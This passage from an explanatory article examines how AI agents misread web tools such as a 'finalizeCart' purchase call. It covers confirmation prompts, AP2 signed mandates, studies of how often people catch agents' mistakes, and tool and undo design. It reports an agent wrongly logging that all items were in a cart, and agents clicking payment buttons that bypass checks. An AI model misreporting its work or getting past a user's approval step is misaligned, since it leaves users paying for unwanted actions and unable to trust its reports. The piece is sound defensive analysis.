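- "Interactive" shows a question on the page, as the old command did, for a user who is at the browser.
- "Form" sends the agent's software a list of fields. The software draws the form, wherever the user is, and returns the answers.
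- "Url" gives the user a web address to open for a sensitive step such as signing in or paying.

For finalizeCart, the "url" mode would suit a remote user well, because the shop could send a link to its own order page, where the user could check the lamp and the price on a phone. With "form", the agent's software would display the question, so the shop would have to rely on that software to show the total accurately. According to W3C's minutes of 11 June, Walderman noted that a form can keep answers from the language model but not from the agent's software. Farolino had become more sceptical of "form", and pointed out that a tool can already open another page when the user needs to do something there. He also said that the browser can't always detect that an agent is in control, which makes it hard to decide where to send the question.

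The group agreed to specify "interactive" first and keep discussing the other two. But Farolino did not want unfinished commands in the draft. When François Beaufort asked whether to remove the old interface until its replacement was ready, Farolino agreed and prepared the change.

Google's pages have since been inconsistent about whether developers can use the old command. Chrome for Developers' security guidance, updated on 1 September, still lists requestUserInteraction as part of the draft, and Chrome for Developers' introduction, updated on 7 October, says sites can include a command that requests a confirmation dialog. But in the detailed instructions by Klepper and Beaufort, updated on 16 October, a tool's function receives only its inputs and a signal that the user or agent has cancelled the call. The Chinese version, Klepper and Beaufort's *命令式 API* (2026), was updated on 26 November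 and covers features planned as far ahead as Chrome 160, but it has no command for asking the user.

A developer can still have the function show an ordinary dialog on the page and wait for a click, but some agents can also click buttons. An agent that believes it is opening a cart might press "Pay $80" to get past an unexpected dialog. A dedicated command could let the browser block the agent's clicks until the user answers, which is a good reason to finish developing the command. The design may well change again, because W3C's minutes show that on 20 August the WebMCP group was still waiting for reviews by the TAG and W3C's privacy and security groups.

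### How AP2 ties approval to one checkout

A payment service can enforce a confirmation even if neither the agent nor the website asks for one. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 because existing payment systems are designed on the assumption that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 instead relies on mandates, signed records of what the user has authorized. A Checkout Mandate authorizes the shop to complete an order, and a Payment Mandate authorizes the payment.

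Suppose that the shop behind finalizeCart uses AP2 and the user is present. The purchase has six steps:

1. The agent and the shop put together a cart, as AP2 sets out.
2. The shop creates a checkout, a record of the order, and signs it digitally. Anyone with the shop's public key can detect a later change. The shop won't continue without a mandate.
3. The agent picks one of the user's cards from a "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, and assembles the contents of both mandates. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* requires these to include the checkout that the shop signed.
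4. A "Trusted Surface" shows the user the order and obtains a signature. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes this as an interface with no agent in it.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and releases a payment credential for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the mandate matches its order, and its payment processor checks the Payment Mandate and takes the money. Both issue receipts.

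The link between the signature and the order is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a document. If C is the checkout the user saw, the mandate contains its hash, H(C). Before completing the order, the shop takes its latest version of the checkout, C′, and goes ahead only if

H(C′) = H(C).

Changing the total from $80 to $95 would change the hash, so the shop would refuse the old approval and the user would have to sign again. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, the Payment Mandate contains the same hash, so nobody can use the approval for the lamp to pay for a different order.

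Even if an agent mistakes finalizeCart for a preview, it can't skip step 4, because the shop will ask for a mandate that the agent can't sign for the user. The user then sees an $80 order and can refuse it. For purchases through AP2, g is therefore 1 however confident the agent is. AP2's designers treat every language model as a potential attacker, but the same rules stop honest mistakes too. AP2 also requires ordinary, predictable code to do all the checking, even where the responsible party is an agent.

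This protection depends on what the Trusted Surface shows. A hash proves which checkout the user signed for, but not that the user saw its contents. If the surface displayed a summary written by the agent, such as "Review your cart", the user could sign for the lamp without knowing it. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for communication between agents and shops, can work with AP2. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires the agent's platform to verify the shop's signature before showing the checkout, and requires the shop to refuse any order without a mandate.

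Someone must also vouch for the surface. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes one version in which the shop and payment companies trust the issuer of the user's digital credential to ensure that the surface creates mandates only with proper consent. In another, the surface belongs to the company that provides the agent. That can work if the company keeps the surface separate from the model, but it would be responsible for both the agent's mistakes and the screen that should reveal them.

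### When the user has approved only limits

AP2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The user signs an "open" mandate in advance, which contains the agent's public key and limits on what it may buy, such as one desk lamp for no more than $100. When the agent finds a lamp, it signs a "closed" mandate for that checkout with its own private key, without prompting the user. The closed mandate includes a hash of the open one, and the companies involved check that the order is within the limits.

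If the agent misreads finalizeCart while it holds this mandate, the $80 order can go through even if the user meant to compare lamps first, because the limits do not cover that. The expected loss on this order is then the same as without a prompt. For the $2,000 flight, the check would block the purchase and reduce the expected loss to zero. An open mandate limits the loss from a misreading but does not make a misreading less likely.

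The limit can also fail if the agent uses one mandate twice. An agent that treats finalizeCart as a way to display a cart might call it again when no cart appears. AP2 forbids the agent's software from approving a second order under the same mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. The software must keep these receipts where the language model can't alter them. Credential providers and payment companies may also reject the second order, but AP2 does not require them to.

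The table shows how both kinds of approval deal with some possible misreadings. It assumes that the open mandate has a $100 limit and that the user reads any prompt:

| What happens | User approves each order | User has approved only limits |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that seems to show the cart places an $80 order | The user can refuse it | The order goes through |
| A tool that seems to hold a $2,000 flight buys it | The user can refuse it | The check refuses it |
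| The total rises from $80 to $95 after approval | The shop must ask again | The order goes through |
| The shop charges a saved card without using AP2 | No protection | No protection |
| A tool that seems to save a draft sends the email | No protection | No protection |
| A tool that seems to list old files deletes them | No protection | No protection |

Saved cards are the most serious gap in shopping, as they are for ChatGPT Wallet. AP2 can close this gap only at shops that use the protocol for every agent purchase.

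### Messages and files

AP2 has mandates only for checkouts and payments, so it can't stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a file. The same method could work there if the service that carries out the action took on the shop's role. An email service could prepare the message, calculate a hash of the text, recipients and attachments, and refuse to send anything without the user's signature on that hash. The prompt would come from the service's own data:

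> Send this email now?
> To: all-staff (214 people)
> Subject: Draft budget
> Attachment: salaries.xlsx
> You can't unsend it.
> [Send to 214 people] [Keep as draft]

An agent working on its own might describe the same call as "Save your budget email?" Before deleting files, the service could give the number of files, their names and how long it will keep copies. A user about to lose 300 photographs needs to know whether they will still be in the trash tomorrow, and the storage service can answer that much better than an agent that mistook the deletion for making a list.

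## Do people notice the mistake when they are asked?

Even an accurate prompt won't prevent a mistake if the user presses "Pay $80" without reading it. The earlier examples were based on the assumption that users catch nine in ten mistakes. In experiments with agents, people have caught between about one in seven and three in four.

With p at 2%, L at $80 and c at $0.30, the rule p × d × L > c requires

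d > 0.30 ÷ (0.02 × 80) = 18.75%.

If users catch fewer than about 19% of unwanted orders, the prompts cost more than they save. For a $2,000 flight, the threshold is 0.75%, so a prompt can be worth showing even if almost everyone ignores it.

### Warnings on phones and in browsers

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied whether people pay attention to permission prompts. They surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 install an app on their own phones. At the time, the last page before installation listed what an app would be able to do, such as send text messages. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the list during a given installation. In the laboratory study, 42% did not know that such lists existed, and only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

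If only people who look at a prompt can catch a mistake, 17% attention puts d just below the break-even point. But Android's lists described general abilities an app might never misuse, while a purchase prompt shows a sum the user is about to lose. Even so, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

The design of a warning matters a great deal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings on this point.

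Repetition also matters, because people pay less attention to a prompt as they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they viewed security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply by the second showing, but fell less if the warning's appearance kept changing. So people take in less of a warning they have seen before, although a brain scan can't show whether they would approve an unwanted purchase.

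### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly everything it asks about. The approval rate was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97% in its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode replaces most prompts with an automated check, and Anthropic has an interest in defending its product. The company argues that such a high rate suggests many users click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe.

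The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people notice mistakes. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, 20 of them for unwanted actions. A careful user might reject all 20, plus 10 harmless ones out of caution, and so approve 97%. A user who rejected 30 at random without reading any would also approve 97%, but would stop fewer than one of the 20 unwanted actions on average. The share of unwanted actions rejected, d, would be 100% for the careful user and an average of 3% for the other.

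Other behavior suggests that many people do want to avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people who used agents said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

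People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki gives a figure above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, who also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text reposted in The Greek Courier, cautions that part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings. Experienced users may have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. That can work for code, which a programmer can often restore, but once a user sees that finalizeCart has placed an order, it is too late to interrupt.

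*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than from growing trust. If a user approved five harmless calls without reading the prompts, software that learned from those clicks could wrongly treat them as a sign of trust and make a sixth call, which spends $80, without asking.

Following the same people over time only partly separates habit from justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The submissions had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period.

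Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during those months. Better code would get more approvals and fewer comments, so both trends could appear even if reviewers were as careful as before.

To measure inattention, a study has to include requests that the researchers know are wrong and count how many of those people approve. It also needs correct requests, because someone who rejects everything would otherwise look perfectly attentive. Mistakes should be about as rare as in ordinary use, since people may read more closely when they expect trouble. To measure habituation, researchers should randomly decide whether the mistake comes early or late in a session. If it came late mainly for people who work quickly, a lower detection rate might reflect how those people work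 rather than habituation.

### Experiments with planted mistakes

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

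This experiment is the closest to ordinary use in that each person saw a single bad request among many routine ones. But it may underestimate how much attention people pay, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files or money at stake, and a shell command is harder to read than "Pay $80". The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

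Shoppers are more like the participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), none of whom worked in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them. The 34 participants who were asked to approve or deny each action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others, so they were distinguishing between the two.

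Some of those approvals were probably deliberate. Most participants (88%) let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome. Only 32% approved a $25 airport lounge pass, the closest of these to an accidental order, and 35% approved $12 travel insurance. However, the prompts described each action accurately and in plain language, so the result does not apply to prompts that repeat the agent's misreading.

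Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv", which it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name look fine, so the user can recognize the problem only by knowing what is in the file.

Eighty volunteers, in four groups of 20, each judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones. The group shown a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Approval fell to 43% in the group shown the exact details of the call, and to 33% in the group that also saw the user's original instruction and a log of the agent's steps. The fourth group saw the same facts linked in a statement of what the action would do, and approved 24%. With groups of 20, the difference between 33% and 24%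 could be due to chance.

The table applies these detection rates to the $80 order, with p at 2% and each prompt costing $0.30:

| Experiment | Mistakes caught | Saving per prompt, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all testers | 13.6% | –$0.08 |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | –$0.22 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | $0.42 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.7% | $0.65 |
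| Hossain and colleagues, effect stated | 75.8% | $0.91 |

The positive figures are probably too optimistic because unsafe actions were common in the experiments. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study and 39% of the actions in Yan's were unsafe, whereas the example assumes 2%. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. An accurate purchase prompt might work better than Anthropic's shell-command prompts and worse than the other experiments suggest, but only a test with rare mistakes and real purchases would show how well it works.

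The $0.30 cost per prompt is also uncertain. Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or roughly 8 seconds each. At $20 an hour, that is about 4 cents per prompt, and the break-even d would be below 3%. The cost is higher for someone who has to stop other work to answer.

More informative prompts also take longer to read. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' study typically took 33 seconds to decide when the prompt stated the effect, compared with 16 seconds for the short description. They also refused 14% of the safe requests, compared with 8%. Suppose the cost of a prompt rises in proportion to reading time, and wrongly refusing a wanted order costs the user the $2 of effort the agent would have saved. The more informative prompt then prevents an extra $0.49 of losses per $80 call but adds about $0.42 of costs, so it is barely worthwhile. For the $2,000 flight, it prevents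 about $12 of extra losses.

Low attention also strengthens the case for leaving the last step to the user. If users catch only 13.6% of mistakes, asking is never the cheapest option for the $80 order. Making the call without asking costs less when p is below about 2.4%, and letting the user place the order costs less when p is higher. With the earlier d of 90%, asking was the cheapest option for any p from 0.42% to 17%.

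### Checking a longer piece of work

Some studies looked at people who review an agent's finished work or follow it as it goes. These tasks require more of people than answering a purchase prompt, but the studies show how people can pay attention and still miss an error.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the automatic checks did not catch the fault, participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A user's confidence in their own checking is therefore a poor guide to whether they need to look again.

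A visible fault made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a user who notices one unwanted order may be just as likely as before to miss another a few purchases later.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, one participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent logged that all three items were in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

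In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. In the third study, an interface built around such a list helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their overall accuracy. It also raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

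The pizza order and the flowchart both suggest that users could miss a mistake involving finalizeCart. "Add the lamp, open the cart, report the total" is a reasonable process, so a user who checks only whether the steps make sense will find nothing wrong.

Hossain and colleagues report in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) that people who supervised web agents were better able to avoid manipulative designs, but supervising took more mental effort and tended to narrow their attention too much.

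### Keeping prompts for consequential calls

The usual advice is to ask less often, so that people take each prompt more seriously. Anthropic's fall from 17% to 5% supports this advice, but Yan's study does not show this benefit. In a second group, a model let 8 of the 18 actions run and asked about the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of those 7, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. This is weak evidence against the advice, because a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for people to tire of prompts.

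A third group in the study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group asked to approve every action, but their rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan extended recruitment for this group alone, so its members may have differed from the others. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will make people more careful.

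Showing fewer prompts can be worthwhile even if users pay no more attention to each one, as long as the remaining prompts come before the risky calls. In the earlier example, p was 40% for one call in 20 and zero for the others. A prompt before only the risky calls is worth its cost if users catch just 1% of the mistakes, because the expected loss on each of those calls is $32. When p is that high, however, leaving the purchase to the user costs even less.

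A careless click on "Always Allow" can remove every later prompt for the same tool. *Options, Not Clicks* proposes limiting such permissions to defined conditions. For example, a shopper could always allow finalizeCart when the amount due is zero, and the software would still show a prompt before the first order that costs money.

### A different look or a different question

Anderson and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt to spend money should not look like a prompt to share a location or open a file. A browser could use a distinct layout for purchases and vary it from time to time. But constant changes would make genuine prompts harder to recognize, and people can get used to variety too. A striking design also doesn't help if the text says "Show your cart?"

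Another approach is to replace "Yes" and "No" buttons, which let users approve by habit, with buttons that make them choose an outcome, such as "See my cart" and "Pay $80". This also makes a wrong choice easier to correct, since a user who wants the lamp but presses "See my cart" only has to place the order from the next page. Four of the 12 participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they wanted an alternative to accepting or rejecting what the agent proposed.

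The two buttons resemble cognitive forcing functions, which make people think about a problem before or while they receive an AI's help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that these can reduce overreliance on AI. The comparison is imperfect, because a shopper can learn to press "Pay $80" as automatically as "Yes". A direct test would randomly give shoppers one pair of buttons or the other, have the agent misread a tool a few times, and count both the unwanted orders and the wanted ones that people failed to place.

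### Approval of a whole plan

An agent can also present its plan at the start and ask for approval once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as a way to reduce interruptions. People seem to engage more with plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a plan gives users many more things to disagree with, such as the order of the work, so the higher figure doesn't show that they are better at finding mistakes.

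*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in an agent's plans, using 248 participants and six everyday tasks, including payments and travel bookings. Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. The study scored how well participants' trust matched each plan's quality, from 0 to 1. Average scores were between 0.75 and 0.97 for the good plans but between 0.03 and 0.27 for the flawed ones, because most people trusted the flawed plans too. Letting participants edit the plans did not correct this, and on average made the plans slightly worse.

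Editing did help with one flawed plan, which combined two payments in a single step, so the agent made only one of them. Between 10% and 13% of participants got the right result with edits, compared with none without them.

In another task the plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. Only 6% of participants got the right result when the agent ran unsupervised, compared with 23% of those who could step in during execution. Checking the plan could not have revealed the error, because the agent had not yet made it.

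A misread tool creates the same difficulty, except that the mistake is already in the plan and the user can't see it. An agent that mistakes finalizeCart for a preview might propose to add the lamp, show the cart and report the total. This plan matches the user's request, so even a careful reader would approve it. If the software treats that approval as permission for every call in the plan, the order will go through without another prompt. Approval of a plan can safely replace prompts for searches and other harmless steps, but the software should still pause before any call that may spend money and show the user the shop's own total.

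## Can tools be designed so that a misreading does little harm?

Many people approve prompts without noticing a mistake, so a site should also make mistakes less likely and easier to reverse. Its developer can split an ambiguous tool into two with plain names and distinct effects, or give the user a way to undo the action.

### Two tools in place of finalizeCart

The shop could replace finalizeCart with one tool that returns the cart and its total, and another that places the order:

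| | get_cart_total | place_order |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Returns the items, delivery charge and total in the shopper's cart. Places no order." | "Buys everything in the cart now and charges the shopper's saved card. Needs the total and token from get_cart_total." |
| Inputs | None | The exact total and the order token |
| Result | Items, total, and a token that expires in 15 minutes | Order number, amount charged and deadline for cancelling |

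Both tools are well within the lengths that Chrome for Developers recommends, which are 30 characters for a name and 500 for a description.

The token is a code that the shop issues for one version of the cart. When the agent calls place_order, the shop checks that the token is unused and still valid, that the items and prices haven't changed, and that the agent supplied the right total. If any check fails, the shop refuses the order and returns an error message with the reason.

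An agent that wants to show the user the cart now has an obvious tool for the job. It could still misread one of the tools, with these results:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent calls get_cart_total, believing that it buys the lamp | No order. The user may wrongly expect a delivery |
| The agent calls place_order first, believing that it shows the cart | The shop refuses because there is no token, and the error message reveals what the tool does |
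| The agent gets a token, then calls place_order, believing that it opens a checkout page | The shop charges $80 |
| The agent calls place_order again because no checkout page appeared | The shop refuses because the token has been used |
| The total rises from $80 to $95 between the two calls | The shop refuses, and the agent has to get the new total |

In the third case, the design does not prevent the misreading, because a token proves only that the agent has fetched the current total, not that the user has seen it or wants to buy. The plain description does make this misreading less likely.

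The shop can close the gap by tying the order to the user's approval. For consequential actions, Chrome for Developers recommends a short-lived private grant that covers one exact version of a draft and expires if anyone edits the draft. In the example, place_order would work only after the user pressed "Pay $80" on the shop's page. AP2 does something similar with signatures.

### Chrome's advice on writing tools

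Chrome for Developers recommends that each tool have a single function. This rule alone would not have prevented the original mistake, because a finalizeCart tool that only places orders already follows it. The more useful advice here is to choose names that distinguish carrying out an action from starting it.

The same page also warns that agents find it harder to choose correctly when a site offers more tools or tools that overlap, which is harder to reconcile with the two-tool design. Splitting finalizeCart is still worthwhile because showing a cart and buying its contents are clearly different, but adding a third tool called "prepare_order" could bring the confusion back.

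Chrome for Developers also recommends describing what a tool does rather than what it doesn't do. The phrase "Places no order" goes against that advice, but an exception seems justified when the limit is what the agent most needs to know.

Developers should also avoid relying on the agent to follow an exact sequence of steps. The token fits this advice because the shop's code enforces the sequence and the error message gives the next step. In a similar example from the Chrome tutorial, if the agent tries to filter flights before searching for them, the site returns an instruction to search first.

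A site can also offer a tool only on the pages where it is useful. If place_order is available only at checkout, an agent that is still browsing lamps cannot call it.

### Which of Shopify's tools can place an order

Shopify's launch announcement, *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts*, lists ten tools for a shop's ordinary pages, and none of them can place an order. The closest is proceed_to_checkout, which only moves the shopper to the checkout page.

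According to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*, the checkout page now has its own tools, including complete_checkout, which places the order "after the buyer confirms it". How much this protects the user depends on who asks for confirmation. A confused agent can't skip the question if Shopify's checkout asks the buyer directly, but it could if Shopify relies on the agent to ask. Shopify's *Carts and checkout for agents* says the buyer may have to log in, pass a payment check or complete a review step on the page, but it does not say that any of these is required for every order.

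Shopify also has an MCP server for agents that run outside the buyer's browser. In its *Checkout MCP*, complete_checkout submits the payment and places the order. The agent should call it only when the checkout is ready, the buyer has reviewed the summary and confirmed the order, and the agent has a payment credential. Agents with general access don't call it and instead give the buyer a link to finish the purchase on the shop's site.

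The underlying protocol has similar rules. UCP's *Checkout Capability* requires the user to finalize the order in a trusted interface, unless the companies involved support AP2's signed approvals.

Even so, Shopify's documentation is inconsistent in a way that could mislead an agent's developer. *Carts and checkout for agents* describes the MCP server's complete_checkout as finalizing the checkout "after the buyer completes payment on the storefront". A developer who read only that page might expect the tool to record a payment the buyer had already made, when it actually submits one.

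Users can also give up approval of individual orders. In July 2025, Shopify barred agents from completing purchases without a "final human review", according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Adds Guardrails to Control Agentic Purchases* (2025). By default, the agent only prepares the checkout and the user pays, but Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents* now describes an optional setting that lets an agent pay without approval, within a weekly, monthly or total budget. As with AP2's open mandates, an unwanted order within the budget would still go through.

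Separating the tools also makes other misreadings less serious. Shopify's update_cart replaces the whole cart with the items the agent sends, so an agent that sends only a lamp, expecting to add it, would remove everything else. But this mistake costs no money, and the tool returns the new cart, so the agent can notice what is missing. If the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it, the tool does not update the cart.

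Other companies also separate preparing an order from completing it. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* has separate operations for creating, updating and completing a checkout, and each returns the full totals. storekit, an ordering platform for food venues, offers no checkout tool, so the customer has to pay on the page.

These designs don't help if the agent bypasses the tools and clicks the page's payment button. Shopify tells agents not to do this, but an agent that mistakes the button for a preview button may break the rule without realizing it.

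### Drafts, previews, delays and cancellation

For actions other than purchases, a draft often serves the same purpose as showing the cart. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists separate tools named create_draft and send_message, so a user can read an email before it goes out. The server also has tools named "reply" and "forward", which an agent could mistake for ways to prepare a draft. It can also prompt the user to approve sensitive actions such as sending an email.

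A draft is less suitable for booking the last seat on a flight, because saving the form does not reserve the seat. The service also has to store the draft reliably. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them. Plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich editor was lost in all three.

A preview shows what a call would do without doing it. This works well for deleting files, because the user can see, for example, that the list includes 300 photographs. Some tools offer a preview through an optional input, such as "dry_run", but if the agent leaves it out, the tool may delete the files. The preview should therefore be the default or a separate tool. Previews are less useful for an order to buy shares at the market price, because the price may change before the order goes through.

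With delayed sending, the service accepts an email but holds it for a minute or an hour. This works for a routine message to a colleague, but not for a login code that expires in five minutes. It also can't help once someone has read the message.

Cancelling can undo an order that hasn't shipped, but not the purchase of a nonrefundable ticket. In the Chrome tutorial, the cancel_order tool rejects requests to cancel an order that has already shipped and refers the user to the returns policy. Cancellation rights vary between shops, so Shopify suggests giving an agent instructions such as "Don't buy items from stores that don't accept returns."

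An agent could handle cancellation better if it knew the deadline. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that uses a language model, proposes that every call return an "undo context" containing the information needed to reverse the action and any time limit for doing so. If one call books a hotel that can be cancelled until Friday and a flight that can be cancelled until Tuesday, the deadline for undoing both is Tuesday. *NaSh* also notes that some services can undo an action without refunding the payment.

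Many actions can't be completely undone. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and provisionally labelled 115 of the 203 that change something as irreversible. That proportion is only a rough guide, because when one author reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the original labels. Most of the other ratings classed the tool as harder to reverse than the original label had.

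Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for fully restoring the earlier state. Someone must have a complete record of it, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A message that a colleague has read fails the last condition, even if the user can delete it from the colleague's inbox.

Undoing one change can also destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an old copy of a file erased every later edit by someone else. A method that merged the versions kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

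### Undo instead of a warning

In 2007, the designer Aza Raskin argued in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, published in A List Apart, that software should let people reverse mistakes instead of asking whether they are sure. People are so used to clicking "OK" that they may notice a mistake only afterward. Raskin thought a louder warning would make them want to dismiss it faster, and that if they had to type something to continue, they would concentrate on the typing rather than on whether to go ahead. His preferred model was Gmail, which deletes a message without asking but offers an undo link and keeps the message in the trash. David Platt made a similar case in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, calling confirmation boxes completely ineffective.

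The low detection rates in Anthropic's experiment support the first half of Raskin's argument, but the second half is harder to apply to agents. Raskin was writing mainly about people who delete their own work, who know what they have just clicked and usually notice a slip within seconds. A user whose agent misreads finalizeCart did not click anything, may be away from the computer, and may have a message from the agent saying that the cart is ready for review. An undo link that disappears after ten seconds would not help much. Fowler, for example, learned of Operator's egg purchase minutes later.

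Suppose a shop lets buyers cancel the $80 order for a full refund within an hour. Let u be the chance that the user notices an unwanted order and cancels it in time. The expected loss with this right to cancel, but no prompt, is p × L × (1 − u). With a prompt that always appears, but no right to cancel, the expected cost is p × L × (1 − d) + c. The right to cancel is therefore better when

u > d − c ÷ (p × L).

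With p at 2% and c at $0.30, the results are:

| Order | u needed if users catch 90% of mistakes at the prompt | u needed if they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 71% | Any |
| $2,000 | 89% | 13% |

If most people ignore prompts, an undo can be the better choice even if few people use it in time. But if a purchase prompt works well, the undo has to work nearly as well to replace it, and the chance that an absent user undoes a purchase in time (u) could be far below 71%.

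A site can raise u by telling the user directly what it did. UCP requires shops to send a confirmation email after a completed checkout. If the subject line were "You bought a lamp for $80. Cancel by 3 p.m.", a user who had only asked to see the cart would have a good chance of spotting the error.

Software can't always detect a misreading. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that adapt the Saga pattern, a database technique from 1987, for agents. One of them, SagaLLM, prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. But the software registers a misread call to finalizeCart as a success, so nothing triggers the cancellation.

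Research on undoing agents' actions is also at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for reversing outside effects, such as payments, were rarer still.

### Costs and existing tools

The two-tool design adds a call to each purchase. If the call takes two seconds and the user's time is worth $20 an hour, it costs about one cent. The call is worthwhile if it prevents one unwanted $80 order in every 7,200 purchases.

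The work for the site is a larger obstacle. The shop has to issue and check tokens, handle expired ones and test what happens when a cart changes between calls. A cancellation window may also delay shipping or require the shop to hold stock. Raskin acknowledged that a warning is the easiest option for a programmer, and it probably still is. But when shops share a platform, its supplier can do most of this work once. Shopify provides its WebMCP tools to many of its shops automatically.

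A company that builds an agent can't redesign another company's tools. If a single call to a shop's finalizeCart tool charges the card, the agent's builder can't split that call into two steps. Until the shop redesigns the tool, the agent's software still needs a confirmation prompt, a spending limit or a rule against calling it.

A shop that makes the change should also deal with the old name. On a web page, the shop can withdraw finalizeCart immediately. If some agents still depend on it, the shop could keep the name but have the tool return only the cart and a message that purchases now require place_order. An agent that expected a preview would then get one, and an agent that expected a purchase would have to call place_order.

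## Who bears the loss when an agent completes an unwanted purchase?

Even with better tools and prompts, agents will sometimes buy an item, such as the $80 lamp, that the user only wanted to look at. If the shop won't take it back, someone has to bear the loss. Huang's slides call the finalizeCart case a "tri-party ambiguity" between user, agent and site, and leave open whether the agent should be responsible for its wrong inference or the site for its choice of name. An AI agent has no money, so in practice a claim against it is a claim against the company that provides it.

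### The case against each party

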